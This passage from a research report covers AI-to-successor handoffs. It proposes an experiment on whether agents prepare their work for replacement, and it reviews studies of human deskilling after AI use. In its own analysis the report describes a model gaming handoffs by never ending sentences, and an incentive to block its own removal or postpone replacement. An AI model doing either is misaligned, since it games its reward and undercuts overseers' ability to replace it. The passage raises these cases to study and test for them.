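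After training, the two versions were about equally good alone, solving 55.6 and 54.9 percent of problems within four attempts. Jiao and colleagues made each of them alternate with the untrained copy at every step of the reasoning. The model that had trained alone kept 94.3 percent of its score, and the one that had trained with a partner kept 99.8 percent. Penalizing the model for drifting from the untrained copy didn't achieve the same result. A weak penalty had no effect on handoffs, and a strong one reduced the model's ability by more than five points.

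Training can make a model's work easier to continue with almost no downside, at least in written math. The gain was small in absolute terms, with the new pair at 54.7 percent and the old at 52.4. The model also always got control back a moment later, so it never had to leave work for someone else to finish alone.

Jiao and colleagues switched models after words instead of sentences because a model could avoid handoffs at the end of a sentence by never ending its sentences. As the model became better than its partner, this would become an easy way to raise its reward. The incentive to block removal, which the takeover objective creates in theory, could therefore appear even in a model that only writes out solutions.

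### A test of the preference itself

None of these studies tests whether an agent will give something up so that its work remains usable after it is removed. The design below is original to this report, but it uses the frozen files from KC and Budathoki, the comparison with a fresh start from Ganz and colleagues, and the matched training from Jiao and colleagues.

The task takes place in a simulated company, where the agent moves customer records to a new database while orders keep coming in. Some steps can't be undone, such as emails to customers and payments to a supplier. At the end, a program scores whether the records are right, whether customers got their orders and whether anyone paid a bill twice.

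Two groups of agents start from the same model and train on the same tasks for the same length of time. The first trains on the takeover objective, and the second trains without interruptions. A third group, trained with the same random takeovers but scored only until the agent is removed, would help explain any difference. A fourth would get no extra training, only an instruction to prepare for replacement. If the instruction worked as well as the training, the training would be unnecessary.

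In the test, the program picks the moment of removal at random before the run begins and gives no warning. At that moment it copies the whole simulated company. The agent carries on in one copy, and the successor takes over in the other. The difference between the final scores is an estimate of the dependence gap from that moment on. In a third copy, the successor does the whole job from the beginning. If the successor scores higher there than with the inherited work, the agent has left it worse off than if the agent had never started.

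Every group gets the same successor, which should be a model that none of them trained with, because an agent could learn the quirks of a partner it trained with. The successor receives the company's files, including anything the agent chose to put in them, but no automatic trace. The test should be run once with a weaker successor and once with a stronger one, because the successor's ability mattered so much in the coding study.

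A more capable agent might write good notes anyway, so notes alone wouldn't prove a preference. To measure the preference, the task can offer two routes and vary how many points the agent gives up by taking the safer one. Suppose a quick route scores 100 if the agent stays and 30 if it is removed. A staged route, which keeps both databases usable throughout, scores $100-c$ if the agent stays and $90-c$ if it is removed, where $c$ is the number of points given up. An agent that has fully learned the takeover objective with a 20 percent chance of removal expects 86 from the quick route and $98-c$ from the staged one, so it should take the staged route whenever $c$ is below 12. An agent that cares only about its own finished work should take the staged route only if $c$ is zero. Researchers could run the task with many values of $c$ to see how many points each group is willing to give up.

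The test also needs to give the agent a way to keep control, such as a setting that postpones its replacement at a small cost to the company. This setting should be absent during training, when nothing the agent does can affect the timing of its replacement. If the first group uses the setting more often than the second, the training has made the agents more inclined to keep control as well as better prepared to hand it over.

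Researchers would need about 400 independent runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two success rates near 50 percent, and about 1,600 to detect a 5-point difference. With 181 runs for each kind of handoff, KC and Budathoki couldn't establish that a 5-point gain for Qwen was real. Ganz and colleagues ran 58,000, so the testing is affordable, but training several groups of agents on long tasks would cost much more.

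## What happens when people take over from an AI

When one language model replaces another partway through a job, the new model is just as capable as if the old one had never run. But when staff take back a water plant after five years of watching an AI run it, those years may have made them better or worse at the work.

The original removal value leaves this out because it assumes a successor with a fixed policy $\sigma$. A person's policy depends on when the removal happens and on what that person did while the AI was in charge. If we write this policy as $\sigma_t$, the last term of the removal value, which covers everything after the removal, becomes $\gamma^{t}\,V^{\sigma_t}(s_t)$. The AI affects that term through both the state $s_t$ it leaves behind and its influence on the policy of the people who take over.

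In an invented example, the AI has finished plan B for the water plant, so the plant has a simple control system that the staff can run, but the AI runs it day to day. A fifth of the operators leave each year, regardless of experience, and their replacements never run the plant without the AI. The removal value rises linearly with the share of operators who have run the plant without the AI, from 20 if none have to 85 if all have.

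| Years since the AI took over | Operators who have run the plant | Removal value | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 80% | 72 | 18 |
| 2 | 64% | 62 | 28 |
| 3 | 51% | 53 | 37 |
| 5 | 33% | 41 | 49 |

The plan and the pumps are the same in every row. With a neutral level of 50, the plan easily satisfies caution on the first day but fails it after about three and a half years. The skill disappears because new people never learn it, even though nobody in the example forgets anything.

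People can also lose skills they once had, and someone with all the right skills may still not know what the AI has been doing. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which of them an experiment measures.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI to point out possible growths. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648).

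That is six fewer patients in every hundred (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other factors. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

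| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it, and if they mostly ignored it, it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

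The two studies also measured doctors at different points. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may disappear once the AI has been gone for a while. If so, the removal value would be lowest right after the AI is removed, which matters more for a sudden failure than for a planned replacement. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

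### Never acquiring a skill

The experimental evidence is better for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practiced it and then took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a tutor version of it, and the rest had only their notes and textbooks.

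Compared with the classes that had no AI, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent but had almost no effect on exam scores, so its students ended up no better at mathematics than those who used a textbook.

Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor was given the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to offer hints without revealing the answer. The chatbot's answers were right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether those errors had misled the students and concluded that they were not the main cause of the difference in exam results. The students had mostly relied on the chatbot to do the work, so they got less practice. The exam came straight after the practice session, so the trial can't show how long the difference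 lasted.

Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percent of the marks, though the paper reports 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when they take over an AI's code. On average, the assistant didn't make the programmers significantly faster.

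Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
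| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. All the programmers also had less reason to learn the library than someone who would need it at work the next day.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a later test without AI, students who had been allowed to use AI while learning scored 6.7 percentage points higher than those who had not, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Students who mainly used AI to explain things kept their gains, but those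 who had it write for them lost the improvement in their essays once they no longer had AI.

Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that a series of assessments would follow. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible, which is closer to what most employers want. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reported that doctors who trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors.

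People who take over also have to be willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. They solved 57 percent of those three and skipped 20 percent, while people who never had an assistant solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent. However, the rules for excluding participants had probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this, and the gap in problems solved shrank to 71 percent against 77, with no significant difference in skipping. Most of the remaining loss was among people who said they had used the AI to get answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

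This more likely reflects missed practice and lower effort than skill loss, since adults already know how to multiply fractions and ten minutes is hardly long enough to forget. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines almost three years of records from a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT appeared, and reports less study time and less learning. It relies on natural differences between problems because nobody controlled who used AI.

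### Not knowing where the task stands

Even a skilled engineer who takes over a system has to find out what state it is in. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this kind of knowledge by having 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code and then added new features to it without the agent.

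The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features, but worse after statistical adjustment for the quality of their first version. This suggests that the agent had given them better code but a poorer understanding of it. In the notation of the removal value, the agent improved the state $s_t$ and worsened the successor $\sigma_t$. The two effects roughly cancelled on this small task but might not on a larger system.

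In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then searched both for errors the researchers had planted. On average, they finished 20 percent faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11 percent more of the errors. Each program was a single method, so participants had little to keep track of. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

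People who rely on AI for a task can still understand it afterwards. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, the participants had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. Heavy users of the assistant wrote good replies even with little effort, but they did well on the follow-up only if they had also put effort into the task. The experiment took about 21 minutes, so it can't show what someone knows about a job that an AI has run for months.

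### Preparing people, and what it costs

An agent that favored plans that stay sound without it would have to keep people ready to take over, as well as its equipment. Documentation is the easiest method, but it mainly helps people who have the skill and don't know the current state of the task, and only if they take it in. Balepur and colleagues' agent summarized its work and let students review every change, yet the students still knew less about their code. At the water plant, the AI could have an operator explain the current settings back to it each week. This would take some of the operator's time but would show whether anyone had read the notes.

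Practice protects skills that people already have. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot because they were relying on it too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, guidance for ultrasound staff, cites a call for training that preserves the ability to scan and interpret without AI. It found no direct evidence of lost skill in ultrasound, however.

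Suppose that running the water plant without the AI one day a month is enough to keep every operator in practice. On those days, residents get 85 points of service instead of 90, which lowers the yearly average by about 0.16 points. If the AI waits three years before the first practice day, the staff can provide only 53, so residents lose 37 points that day instead of 5. The longer an agent delays practice, the more it reduces service and the more dangerous it becomes, and a manager who sees the first attempt go badly may well cancel the second.

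New staff need a real share of the work. The AI could let them set the doses and step in only when a dose would be unsafe, much as the mathematics tutor gave hints. Working this way can take longer. The programmers who kept thinking took 22 to 24 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who had the AI write everything. The tutor also needed teachers to prepare solutions and notes for every problem. But sharing the work also lets people learn the current state of the task as they go.

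Users may not welcome any of this. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they said they understood less. The Turkish students who did worse on the exam after using the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse. An AI trained on user ratings would therefore tend to learn to hand over answers. Scores from work done with the AI are no better a guide to what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, performance with AI overstated how well the same people did afterwards on their own. Designers who want to reward an agent for keeping people capable have to test those people without it.

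Takeover training would need a similar change. If the simulated operator's skill never changes, practice days only lower the agent's score, and the agent will learn to skip them. The simulation needs operators who improve with practice and get worse without it, at realistic rates. Existing experiments mostly cover minutes or weeks, so designers would have to guess how fast a plant operator loses skill over several years.

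In all of these experiments, people could do the task without AI, at least after some training. But if an AI runs a plant in a way no person could match, practicing that method is useless. The AI then has to keep a simpler method in working order and let people practice that, which is how plan B began.
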